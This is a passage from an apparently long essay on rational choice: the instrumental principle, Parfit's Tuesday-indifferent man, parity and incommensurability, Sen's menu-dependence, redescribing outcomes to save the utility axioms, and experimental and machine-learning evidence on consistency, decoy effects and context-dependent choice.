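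A defender can reply that the axioms describe how to pursue many ends at once, and money pumps are an attempt to prove this. Hampton considered and rejected a defence of this general kind. In the chapter *Expected Utility Theory and Consequentialism* (1998), she argues that some violations of the axioms look too reasonable for the theory to be a correct account of how to satisfy one's preferences. She blames the theory's structure, which she calls "too consequentialist".

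Korsgaard raises a related objection to the idea that a rational person maximises the satisfaction of her desires. If two desires conflict, a rule about choosing means to ends does not determine which to sacrifice, and choosing whatever yields the most total satisfaction presupposes a view about what is good for her. Expected utility theory avoids this objection because it starts with preferences that already rank the options, but it does not explain how a person gets from competing desires to a ranking.

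### Wide and narrow scope

Much of the dispute depends on what the instrumental principle requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* uses the example of a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. The principle has two readings:

- Narrow scope: if he has that intention and that belief, then he ought to intend to kill his rival.
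- Wide scope: he ought to make it the case that, if he has that intention and that belief, he intends to kill his rival.

He can comply with the wide reading by giving up power, but with the narrow one only by planning a murder. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the obvious reason to doubt the narrow reading, which is that the means to an end may be wicked or crazy.

The wide reading has difficulties too. If the ruler cannot change his intention or his belief, he can comply only by intending the killing. And if we ought to do whatever is necessary for doing what we ought, he ought to intend it after all. If he can change his belief, he could comply by persuading himself, against the evidence, that his rival is about to retire. A defender can answer that this breaks a different rule about belief.

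On the wide reading, we can call the ruler incoherent without first deciding whether power is worth having. This weakens Korsgaard's claim that means can be required only if ends are. But the wide reading doesn't help the Humean much, because the ruler's desire for power no longer gives him a reason to kill anyone. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, also denies that we must take the necessary means to ends we merely happen to desire. Finlay illustrates why with someone who longs for world peace, believes that only mass slaughter would bring it about, and reasonably goes on longing for it while doing nothing.

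### The man who ignores Tuesdays

Derek Parfit described a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows the pain will be just as real and that he will feel it, and when Tuesday arrives he minds it as much as anyone would. On Monday his preferences may satisfy every axiom. Parfit still thought them irrational, because the day of the week does not affect how bad a pain is.

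Parfit's man seems mad because he cares about the day of the week. An exploiter could also make money from him, since he would pay on Sunday to move an operation from Wednesday to Tuesday and pay on Tuesday morning to move it back, but people who keep postponing the dentist reverse their preferences in a similar way.

Sharon Street defends him in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She suspects that we condemn him because we picture an ordinary person, whose other values would conflict with his indifference or who would be confused about what Tuesday will be like. Someone whose attitudes really did fit together would be so unlike us that it is much less clear he would be making a mistake. On her view, what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from his own values, so a perfectly coherent man with this indifference has no reason to avoid Tuesday's pain.

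Street is right that intuitions about such a creature deserve only modest trust. Still, she has to accept that on Monday nothing counts against the man choosing an hour of agony on Tuesday, even though it will be as awful for him as for anyone. A Humean could borrow Hubin's advice to Amelia and say that the man has an instrumental reason to get rid of his indifference, because a day of agony would probably interfere with his work or his family. This is good advice, but it leaves out the pain itself, which is the most obvious reason to avoid agony.

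### Deliberating about ends

*Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991) argues against instrumentalism but explains that people find it natural because it is hard to see what could support a practical conclusion except a desire the person already has. One answer is that many desires are too vague to act on. Suppose Ines wants to do something worthwhile with her life. She cannot yet look for efficient means, because she doesn't know what would count as worthwhile. In an essay on Aristotle from the 1970s, David Wiggins argued that the hard part of deliberation is often specifying such an end adequately.

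Henry Richardson built a general theory on the idea in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). In his theory, a person makes her ends more specific so that they fit together, and revises them if they don't. Suppose Ines values both loyalty and honesty, and a friend asks her for a job reference that she could write only by lying. She might come to see loyalty as standing by her friends without deceiving people for them. She would then have changed one of her ends without weighing an amount of loyalty against an amount of honesty.

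Humeans can account for some of this. Hubin allows that a reason to pursue an end can also give someone a reason to pursue its causes, its parts, or whatever meets the criteria for achieving it. So a Humean can say that Ines has only discovered what her original desire involved. That is plausible if she wanted an entertaining evening and settled on the cinema, but less so if she wanted a worthwhile life. Two people could start with the same vague desire for such a life and specify it differently, and one of them might choose badly even though her choice fits that desire.

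Charles Taylor, in *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), distinguished two ways in which people assess their desires. In weak evaluation, someone who wants both a swim and lunch may give up the swim merely because there isn't time for both. In strong evaluation, a person judges some desires worthier than others, using words such as "cowardly" or "generous". A man who wants to ruin his rival may reject the desire as spiteful even if he could satisfy it without losing anything. A Humean can treat this as one more desire, the desire not to act from spite. But Taylor thought that people could misdescribe their motives. Someone who realises that what she called loyalty was mostly a fear of being alone may come to want something different. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Some recent models represent such values as criteria for what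 a person pays attention to when choosing.

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argued that there are several ways of valuing. We respect colleagues, love our children, admire paintings and use tools, and each of these attitudes calls for different conduct. On her expressive theory, an action is rational when it adequately expresses a rational way of valuing someone or something. For example, a woman visits a friend in hospital out of concern for him, and that concern explains why his recovery matters to her. If she saw the visit as just one way to increase happiness in the world, she would be missing something about friendship. Anderson added that people need shared norms to express such attitudes, because no one can decide alone what a gift or a visit means.

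Anderson's critics worry that a person might express concern beautifully and do no good. She can answer that real concern includes wanting the friend to get better, so a careless or useless visit expresses it badly. Consequences then matter again, but only those that matter to someone who cares about the friend.

### When neither option is better

If goods must be valued in different ways, there may be no common scale for ranking them. Philosophers call such goods incommensurable, and many defend incommensurability with the small-improvement argument. Thornley's case of the egg and the album has this form, but the argument also applies to value. Suppose that Ines could become a lawyer or a clarinettist, that neither career seems better for her, and that an extra €500 a year as a lawyer wouldn't change this. Then neither career is better, but they aren't equal either, since the extra money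 would have broken a tie.

Joseph Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. Ruth Chang disagrees, and proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. She compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, that ends with Michelangelo. Chang argues that such a small difference cannot make one sculptor comparable with Mozart and the next incomparable, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. If neither is more creative and they are not equally creative, they are on a par.

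The argument resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap. John Broome uses this resemblance to argue that the apparent fourth relation is really vagueness in the word "better". Just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, it may be indeterminate whether music is the better career, and €500 is too little to settle it. Chang replies that we can stipulate whether a borderline man is bald and lose nothing, but stipulating which career is better would leave a real question unanswered.

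Ignorance would also explain the pattern. Perhaps one career is better for Ines but she can't tell which, so a slightly higher salary doesn't remove her doubt. This is plausible for careers, which nobody can foresee in detail. It is less plausible in Chang's example, where someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds that neither tastes better to her, since she is in an excellent position to know whether one does.

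The explanations lead to different advice. If Ines doesn't know enough about the two careers, she should find out more before choosing. If "better" is vague, more facts may not help, and she can draw the line wherever she likes. If the careers are on a par, Chang thinks Ines can give herself a new reason to pursue one of them by committing to it.

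## Can context be written into the outcomes?

People who can easily compare two options may still choose one in one setting and the other in another. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Amartya Sen (1993) gave an example much like that of the dinner guest who takes the middle-sized piece of meat. A dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit bowl. He would enjoy it, but taking the last one would be rude, so he takes nothing. If the bowl had held two apples, he would have taken one.

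The guest's choices break a rule that Sen called property alpha, which says that if someone chooses an option from a large menu, he must also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it. Sen's example was that if the world champion in some game is Pakistani, he must also be the champion of Pakistan. Anyone who always picks the top option from one fixed ranking obeys the rule, because removing lower options leaves the top one in place. The guest takes the first apple when he could also have the second apple or nothing, but he takes nothing when the second apple is gone. No utility function over the three options fits both choices, because the first apple would need both a higher and a lower utility than nothing.

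Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives a version in which a guest chooses between two pieces of fruit at a time and his host eats the other. He takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples, he politely takes the small one. His preferences are circular, like those of the candidate in the dean's office, though few people would call them foolish.

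Sen concluded that the idea of purely internal consistency is confused. The statements "it is raining" and "it is not raining" contradict each other, but we can't tell whether taking an apple on one occasion and leaving it on another is inconsistent until we know what the guest is trying to do. He has made a mistake if he wants as much fruit as possible, but not if he also wants to avoid being rude.

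### When the menu carries information

In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites you to tea at his home, and you accept. If he had offered you a choice of tea or cocaine, you would have left. This also violates property alpha, because you leave when the menu includes cocaine but stay for tea when it doesn't. But expected utility theory can explain this without redescribing the outcomes, because the offer of cocaine changes your beliefs about your host.

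Suppose that tea with an ordinary host has a utility of 1 for you, leaving has 0.5, and tea with someone who serves cocaine has −4. If you think that one acquaintance in fifty serves cocaine, accepting tea has an expected utility of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−4) = 0.9, so you accept. Once your host offers cocaine, you know what kind of host he is, so accepting tea is worth −4 and you leave, even though your utilities haven't changed.

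Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had described a similar case in 1957. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon when the waiter offers salmon or steak. When he learns that the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs, which he hates, he switches to steak, presumably because a kitchen that serves such things can probably cook a steak.

We can check whether a menu matters only as information by giving people the information beforehand. If you already knew about your acquaintance's cocaine, you would refuse his tea whether or not he offered you cocaine too. But the polite guest already knows all about the fruit, and he still leaves the last apple.

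### Rudeness and fairness as parts of the outcome

The usual defence of the axioms is redescription, which means including a feature of the context in the description of the outcomes. Taking the last apple and taking an apple when another remains then count as different outcomes. The guest prefers taking an apple when another remains to having nothing, and prefers having nothing to taking the last apple. He therefore has a single ranking and always picks the best option available.

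Sen did not object to richer outcomes as such. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he distinguished "culmination outcomes", such as who ends up with which chair, from "comprehensive outcomes", which also include how this came about. A guest at a garden party might be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, yet refuse to rush over and claim it. Sen thought she could still be maximising something, provided her ranking takes account of who chose the chair. He also considered treating norms as limits on what a person may choose. But an observer who knows only which chairs were available and which ones she took cannot tell whether she is consistent.

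Fairness creates the same problem for the independence axiom. The economist Peter Diamond pointed this out in 1967, using a good that only one of two people could have. In Mark Machina's later version, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one. If giving the treat to either child has a utility of 1, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the same as picking a child. The toss would be no better with any other utility, because the average of two equal numbers is that same number.

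A defender can again redescribe the outcomes. Suppose "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" has a utility of 1.2 and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" has a utility of 1, and likewise for Benjamin. The toss is then worth 1.2, and the mother is right to prefer it. The fuller description also explains why she can refuse a second toss. Suppose the coin favours Abigail, and Benjamin asks for another toss, reminding his mother that she would rather toss a coin than give Abigail the treat. She refuses because he has had his chance. Her refusal is consistent with her earlier preference, because she objected only to picking Abigail herself and not to Abigail's getting the treat after a fair toss.

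### A theory that fits every choice

These redescriptions seem right, because the guest does care about manners and the mother about fairness. But Hodgson (2012) argues in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory* that no observation can refute utility maximisation if its defenders may add whatever they like to the outcomes. He distinguishes utility maximisation from the claim that people maximise explicit rewards, such as the money on offer in an experiment. Many experiments have refuted that claim, including ones in which players turn down money because they think the division is unfair.

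Suppose someone chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. A defender of expected utility theory can answer that the two Zs differed in their timing or surroundings, or in what the chooser knew about them. The ranking then runs from one Z through X and Y to the other Z, so it is not circular. Since no two occasions are exactly alike, a defender can always find such a difference.

Hodgson argues that utility maximisation is untestable, but not true by definition. People may maximise nothing at all, though no experiment could establish this. He accepts that science needs some untestable assumptions, such as that every event has a cause. But he objects that a theory that fits any behaviour explains very little, and that the apparent predictions of utility theory come from extra assumptions about what people want.

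Some people prefer $10 for certain to a 2% chance of $1,000, even though the gamble pays $20 on average. Expected utility theory can already explain this preference, because it allows an extra dollar to matter less to people the more they have. Hodgson suggests that a defender could explain it by adding a dislike of risky choices, but the theory doesn't need that addition, so his example makes it look more flexible than it is. By contrast, a defender can explain the Allais choices only by redescribing the outcomes, for instance by adding regret.

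If outcomes could be redescribed without limit, the theory would also no longer work as a standard of rationality. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor called Herb who wants only a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. If "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" count as different outcomes, his preferences are no longer circular.

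The candidate who paid the dean $60 could use the same excuse, saying that a full professorship instead of an associate post differs from one instead of an assistant post. A money-pump argument cannot refute this, because it depends on the job she paid for being the same job she could have kept for free.

### Broome's justifiers

The philosopher John Broome tried to limit redescription in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But between mountaineering and staying at home, he chooses mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would then be cowardly. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains. His preferences become transitive if staying at home counts as two different outcomes, one cowardly and one not.

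Broome proposed that we should treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He called such a difference a justifier. If it really is cowardly to stay at home to avoid the mountains, Maurice has a justifier. Rudeness is a plausible justifier for the guest, and fairness for the mother. Herb apparently has none, so he remains irrational. Broome said we could instead let people divide outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent between outcomes that no justifier separates. He thought the two conditions were essentially the same.

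Either way, we have to judge which preferences are reasonable before we can tell whether someone has violated transitivity. Humeans hope to avoid such judgements, but requiring people to be indifferent between certain outcomes rules out single preferences even when they are consistent with all the others. For example, Parfit's man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays would be irrational if the day of the week cannot justify preferring one pain to another. Broome concluded that Humeans must either accept any pattern of choices as rational or stop being Humeans.

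These judgements often depend on social facts. As Filipović points out, whether Maurice has a good reason to distinguish the two days at home depends on what people count as cowardly and how much they mind cowardice. So two people could have the same preferences for the same reasons, with only one of them being rational.

It is also hard to say which feelings can be justifiers. Filipović imagines Maurice spending his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and feeling silly about it after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly is a justifier, Herb's hatred of Fiat may be one too. Broome would ask whether the feeling makes the outcome worse. Filipović replies that to answer this, we must first decide whether it is rational for Maurice to treat the two days at home differently, which is the question we started with.

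Herb is an easier case than this suggests, because he cares only about returns. A Fiat share pays the same whatever else he could have bought, so the distinction is irrelevant by his own standards. Suppose another investor would be miserable owning Fiat shares when he could have had Volkswagen, and minds this more than losing money. His misery is peculiar, but it makes the purchase worse for him, so there is a good case for letting him count it, just as Maurice may count feeling silly.

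In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, José Luis Bermúdez objects to theories that replace preference with goodness, as Broome's does. He argues that such theories cannot guide action, because people cannot use the "better than" relation between outcomes in their practical reasoning. Broome could answer that people can act on their beliefs about what is better, but those beliefs may be wrong.

### Replies from Dreier and Pettit

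In 1996 James Dreier tried to rescue the Humean view by appealing to preferences between options that nobody could choose between. Maurice prefers home to Rome when those are his options, and he prefers Rome to the mountains. By transitivity, he must prefer "home when the alternative is Rome" to the mountains. He can never face that choice, because when he chooses between home and the mountains, the alternative to home isn't Rome. But he can imagine staying at home without being a coward, and ask whether he would prefer that to climbing. If he wouldn't, or if he doesn't care what he would be turning down, his preferences are circular after all.

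Mamou objects that some sensible people would fail this test. His example is Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves the city. But she chooses home over Rome, because in Rome she would be homesick if she knew she could have stayed at home. She has no preference for "home when the alternative is Rome" over the mountains.

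But in Mauricette's case we should distinguish two trips to Rome, one with homesickness and one without, rather than two days at home. If she prefers the trip without homesickness to staying at home, her preferences are transitive. Mamou accepts that Dreier could extend his test to cover such cases, but objects that people would then have to check a great many imaginary comparisons.

Filipović objects that Herb could pass the test by having all the right imaginary preferences, so the test does not rule out any pattern of actual choices. This is true, but most people with circular preferences would not have those imaginary ones. The candidate in the dean's office, for instance, cares about rank and salary, not about which contract she turned down. Dreier can therefore call her irrational without judging her ends. He cannot criticise someone who sincerely cares about something absurd, but a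 Humean does not want to make that criticism.

Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that people want outcomes because of their properties. The polite guest wants something sweet and wants to behave well, and these properties determine which differences between the outcomes matter to him. Pettit concluded that decision theory depends on folk psychology, our everyday understanding of what moves people, to determine when two outcomes count as the same. Franz Dietrich and Christian List later used a similar idea about properties in a formal model of the apple choice.

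Mamou doubts that we need folk psychology for this, but he agrees that expected utility theory is incomplete. He points out that Savage already required a description of a decision to include everything relevant to the person making it. On this view, the theory can judge Maurice's preferences only after someone has described his options properly, and we need a separate theory of how to describe them. Filipović answers that without such a theory, Herb can insist that it matters to him whether he is turning down Volkswagen or Renault.

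Filipović would rather give up redescription and accept that the axioms hold only in some domains. Transitivity might then be required for Herb's investments but not for Maurice's holidays. This fits our intuitions about both men, but deciding where each domain ends would take much the same judgements about reasons as Broome's proposal does.

### Outcomes that cannot be moved around

Redescription also causes a technical problem. In Savage's theory, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. His theorem assumes that the agent has preferences over every such assignment, which Broome called the rectangular field assumption. These assignments include constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state.

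Savage needs these combinations to separate beliefs from desires. Suppose Ines would rather have a ticket that wins a bicycle if it rains tomorrow than one that wins the same bicycle if it stays dry. We can infer that she thinks rain is more likely, provided the bicycle is worth the same to her in either weather. So the theorem requires outcomes that can be combined with any state and keep the same value.

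"Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is not an outcome of that kind. A constant act with this outcome would give Abigail the treat however the coin landed, but then the toss would not be fair. The theorem therefore requires her mother to rank an act that is impossible by definition. Writing regret into the outcomes causes a similar problem, because one of Savage's acts could give a person "nothing, after passing up a sure million" even if nobody had offered her a million.

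Filipović notes that constant acts are rarely real options, which gives Dreier a precedent for using preferences that nobody could act on. But Dreier's defence does not remove the difficulty, because although Maurice can easily picture a day at home without cowardice, nobody can picture a fair toss that Abigail was certain to win.

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) avoids this problem by assigning both probabilities and utilities to propositions, so a person never has to rank contradictory combinations of outcomes and states. In his theory, however, preferences usually do not determine a single set of probabilities, so an observer can infer less from them about what the person believes.

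### Evidence for a redescription

A redescription is testable if evidence other than the choice it was meant to explain could count against it. The guest's beliefs can provide such evidence. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that even economists who treat preferences as mere summaries of choices must describe options in a way that fits what people believe about them. If the guest thinks there are more apples in the kitchen, he does not believe he would be taking the last one, so someone who explains his restraint by politeness should expect him to take the apple.

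Other people's attitudes can also be evidence for or against the explanation. A researcher could ask the other diners whether taking the last apple is rude before watching what the guest does, as some experimenters do when they measure norms. If none of them would mind and the guest knows it, politeness is a poor explanation.

The best evidence would come from new choices, predicted from a description fixed in advance. Suppose one researcher thinks the guest dislikes taking the last of anything, and another thinks he dislikes being rude. Both expect him to leave the last biscuit at a dinner party, but only the second expects him to eat it when he is at home alone. The second also expects him to accept the last apple if the host insists, so that refusing would be ruder than accepting. If the guest surprised both researchers, a defender of expected utility theory could try a third description,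 but it would also need to predict further choices.

These tests depend on identifying what the guest cares about across different situations. Thoma points out that everyday explanations appeal to broad desires, such as wanting some coffee, while preferences in decision theory are for very specific outcomes, such as coffee in the morning, when one isn't running late and there is enough left for a flatmate. Few people have a separate attitude to each such outcome. She therefore recommends the behavioural reading of utility, and thinks researchers should infer people's broader attitudes from the pattern of their choices. On this reading, a high utility for "an apple when another remains" is a description of what the guest does. He does it because he likes apples and doesn't want to be rude.

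## How the menu and its description change what people choose

The polite guest leaves the last apple because others are at the table. When someone divides points between two accounts on a screen, or picks one of two gambles, there is nobody to offend, so these choices are the most favorable test of the idea that people have a single stable ranking. People are fairly consistent in such tasks as long as the task stays the same. Adding an option or changing the description can change what they choose, though less reliably than textbooks suggest.

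### Dividing points between two accounts

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the choices of ordinary adults fit any utility function. Each of 1,182 members of a Dutch online panel made 25 choices. In each round, the participant picked a position on a sloping line on a graph, which determined how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. The slope changed from round to round, and with it the number of blue points a participant had to give up for each extra red point. At the end, the computer picked one round and one of its two accounts at random, and paid 25 cents for each point in that account.

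Suppose Ines chooses from a line that runs from 100 blue points to 50 red ones, so she gives up two blue points for each red one. She picks 20 blue and 40 red. On a later line, which runs from 50 blue points to 100 red ones, she picks 40 blue and 20 red. On each line, she could have had the division she picked on the other, plus extra points. If she prefers more points to fewer, no utility function fits both choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some utility function fits all of a person's choices from such lines as long as they contain no contradiction of this kind, either between two choices or through a longer chain of them.

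Almost everyone makes inconsistent choices sometimes, so Choi and colleagues measured how much they would have to shrink a person's budgets before the contradictions disappeared. Ines's choices stop contradicting each other once both budgets are a fifth smaller, so she scores 0.8. Someone with no contradictions scores 1. The Dutch adults averaged 0.881, while simulated people who chose at random averaged 0.659. About 23% of the adults had no contradictions, and 45% scored above 0.95, a threshold that the economist Hal Varian had suggested for counting someone as a utility maximiser.

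The scores also seem to reflect something about people's decisions outside the experiment. When the person in charge of a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15–19% more wealth, after the researchers allowed for income and education.

But someone can get a perfect score while choosing badly. A person who put every point in the blue account every time would score 1, because she chose as if only blue points mattered. Yet the two accounts are equally likely to pay, so whenever blue points cost more, the other account would have given her the same chance of a larger payment. When Choi and colleagues counted such mistakes too, the average score fell to 0.733. They also point out that passing the consistency test does not make someone an expected utility maximiser.

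Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Allais*, tested expected utility theory itself. Their 168 American students each made 50 choices among three accounts. The third account makes the test much harder to pass by luck. The researchers simulated people who had a stable ranking of gambles and never took a plainly worse one, but otherwise chose at random. With two accounts, more than 80% of them scored above 0.9 for consistency with expected utility theory, but with three accounts only about 20% did.

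At the 0.95 threshold, 63.1% of the students chose consistently with some utility function, 28.0% with one that never favours a plainly worse gamble, and 16.1% with expected utility theory. Most students therefore failed a requirement more basic than the independence axiom. Theories that give up independence but keep the more basic requirements, as Buchak's does, can account for at most about 12% more of the students than expected utility theory does. Giving up transitivity would not help, because every student whose choices ran in a circle had also directly reversed a choice between two allocations.

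This is a problem for the view that the Allais choices reveal the main flaw in expected utility theory as a description of people. It doesn't affect Buchak's claim that the Allais preferences are reasonable, since many of the students' reversals may just be carelessness or confusion, which nobody defends as reasonable.

### A third option that hardly anyone wants

The screen looks the same in every round of these experiments, so they can't show whether people's preferences would change if the options looked different. The best-known evidence that menus matter is the attraction effect, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982. They found that adding an inferior option to a menu can make people more likely to choose the option it most resembles.

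Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, produced the effect with gambles. They offered some people two options, a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33. They gave others a third option as well, a 28% chance of $30, which has the same odds as the second gamble but a smaller prize. Only one person chose this decoy, but adding it raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%.

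If everyone picked the top option from a fixed ranking, a new option could draw people away from the old ones but never increase the number choosing any of them. This principle, called regularity, is the counterpart for groups of Sen's property alpha. Expected utility theory also can't explain the result by what people learn from the menu, as it can when a host offers cocaine with the tea. People could read the odds and prizes, so seeing a 28% chance of $30 gave them no new information about a 28% chance of $33.

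The compromise effect is a tendency to choose the middle option. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between cameras at about $170 and $240, and people split evenly between the two. When the researchers added a $470 camera, 57% chose the $240 model and 22% the cheapest. This also violates regularity, but a shopper who knows little about cameras might sensibly infer from the menu that the middle of the range suits the average buyer. The compromise effect is therefore weaker evidence against a stable ranking than the attraction effect with gambles.

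Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, had already proposed one explanation for both effects. Someone who isn't sure whether a better chance or a bigger prize matters more will look for a choice she can defend. The decoy helps her because the $33 gamble is better than the $30 one whatever anyone thinks about risk. The middle camera is also easy to defend, as a balance between price and quality. If this is right, both effects should be stronger when people expect to justify their choices to others, and Simonson found that they were. He derived this prediction from his explanation, which counts in its favour because reasons are easy to invent once one knows what people chose.

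Frederick and colleagues then found that the attraction effect largely disappears when the options aren't described with numbers. When another group saw the same gambles with the chance of winning drawn as the shaded part of a wheel, 34% chose the $33 gamble without the decoy and 35% with it. The result was similar for televisions. When people saw a numerical rating of picture quality, adding a poor set at nearly the same price raised the share choosing a $350 set from 33% to 57%. When they saw sample pictures instead, the share fell from 53% to 35%, although this fall did not reappear in a larger follow-up.

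Across their studies, Frederick and colleagues found the attraction effect in four of five cases where people saw only numbers, in two of five that combined numbers with pictures or words, and in none of 27 where people tasted, touched or saw at least one of the qualities for themselves. Sometimes adding a bad option made people less likely to choose the similar, better one. The share choosing Volvic spring water fell from 70% to 52% when the menu also included Duck Fart Spring Water. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, published the same year, reports 91 attempts to produce the effect, only 11 of which reliably succeeded.

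Researchers still disagree about why decoys affect some choices and not others. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* distinguishes features that people can see as larger or smaller amounts, such as the volume of a bottle, from features that they can't, such as colour. In any case, a marketing manager should not expect much from a decoy on a shelf of jam. The effect may matter more for loans, pensions and phone contracts, which people compare largely by their numbers.

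Showing the odds on wheels also changed people's choices when there was no decoy. With only two gambles on offer, 21% of people chose the $33 gamble when they read the odds as percentages, and 34% chose it when they saw a wheel. People in a later study judged the odds on the wheels accurately on average, so misreading them is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A utility function over prizes and probabilities cannot account for the difference.

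### Awarding custody and denying it

People's choices can also change with the question they are asked. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) describes an experiment in which 170 people imagined serving on a jury in a custody case. Parent A had average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a fairly stable social life. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but had minor health problems and a very active social life, and travelled a lot for work.

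Half the participants said which parent should get sole custody, and 64% of them chose Parent B. The other half said which parent they would deny sole custody, and 55% of them also chose Parent B. If the two groups ranked the parents the same way, the second figure should have been about 36%, because denying custody to one parent gives it to the other.

Shafir and colleagues argue that people look for reasons to accept when choosing and reasons to reject when rejecting. Parent B gives them both kinds of reason. In another of their examples, 67% of people preferred a holiday resort with gorgeous beaches, very cold water and no nightlife to one that was average in every way. When other people imagined they had booked both and had to cancel one, only 52% kept the resort with the beaches.

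Later attempts to repeat these results have mostly failed. Many Labs 2, a large replication project published in 2018, gave the custody problem to thousands of people, and the two percentages for Parent B added up to less than 100. In 2021 Subramanya Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated all eight problems from the original research with about a thousand people. Two problems produced the original effect, two produced the opposite effect, and four showed no effect. The custody problem still clearly illustrates how looking for reasons could make people inconsistent, but it is poor evidence that they usually are.

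An older experiment by Paul Slovic, which Shafir and colleagues also discuss, provides more modest evidence that people base choices on reasons. Slovic showed people two gift packages, each containing some cash and a book of coupons, and asked them to fill in a missing amount so that the packages were equally attractive. When they had to choose between the two a week later, 88% took the package with more of whatever they considered more important, cash or coupons. This doesn't contradict expected utility theory, which allows any choice between equally good options, but the theory gives no reason to expect the pattern. It is easier to explain if people were looking for a reason to break the tie, because having more of what they considered more important is an obvious one.

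### Letting one gamble affect the value of another

Experiments on a single problem can show that context sometimes matters, but not how much it matters across the choices people might face. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many pairs as in the largest earlier data set.

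They also changed how researchers compare theories. Researchers usually propose a particular utility function and check how well it fits. Peterson and colleagues used neural networks, programs that learn a function from examples, to search for the best function of a given kind. In the version for expected utility theory, the network could assign any utilities to the prizes, but the program then had to multiply them by the stated probabilities and add up the results. If even the best utility function predicts badly, the problem is the theory rather than an economist's choice of formula.

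The table gives the share of problems in which each kind of theory correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose.

| Kind of theory | What it allows | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any utilities for the prizes | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Also lets people treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are | 82.33% |
| Context-dependent | The value of a gamble can also depend on the other gamble | 84.81% |
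| Mixture of theories | Blends two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, depending on both gambles | 84.15% |

Letting a gamble's value depend on the other gamble raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points over expected utility theory and by 2.5 over prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues also tested a kind of theory in which a gamble's value could depend in any way on its own prizes and probabilities, but not on the other gamble. This improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory improved on expected utility theory, and adding dependence on the other gamble produced the biggest improvement. The other gamble's prizes mattered more than its probabilities.

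The context-dependent network predicts well but is hard to interpret, so Peterson and colleagues built the mixture of theories to find out what it had learned. The mixture has two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses more weight. A further network sets how much of each function to use, based mainly on how good, how bad and how varied the prizes in both gambles are. The mixture predicts almost as well as the context-dependent network and needs less data.

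Part of the improvement may have little to do with changing values. Models like these allow for error by assuming that people often pick the worse of two gambles when the values are close. But if every prize in one gamble beats every prize in the other, nearly everyone will notice, even if the difference is small. Such pairs were among those where taking account of both gambles helped most. Expected utility theory already predicts correctly which gamble most people will choose in these pairs, so context helps by predicting how many people will make a mistake.

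Peterson and colleagues found similar results when they tested the theories on individual participants. This counts against the explanation that no single utility function fits the majority choices because they combine the choices of people who each have their own stable utilities. So how people value a gamble does seem to depend on the other gamble on offer, but a theory that ignores this still predicts the majority's choice four times out of five.

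Researchers have since trained larger models on more varied behaviour. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) used over 90,000 decisions from more than 2,400 two-player games to build a neural network that predicted people's choices better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour. In the same year, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama further trained on 160 psychology experiments written out in ordinary language, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment, and it still did well when the researchers changed the story around a task.

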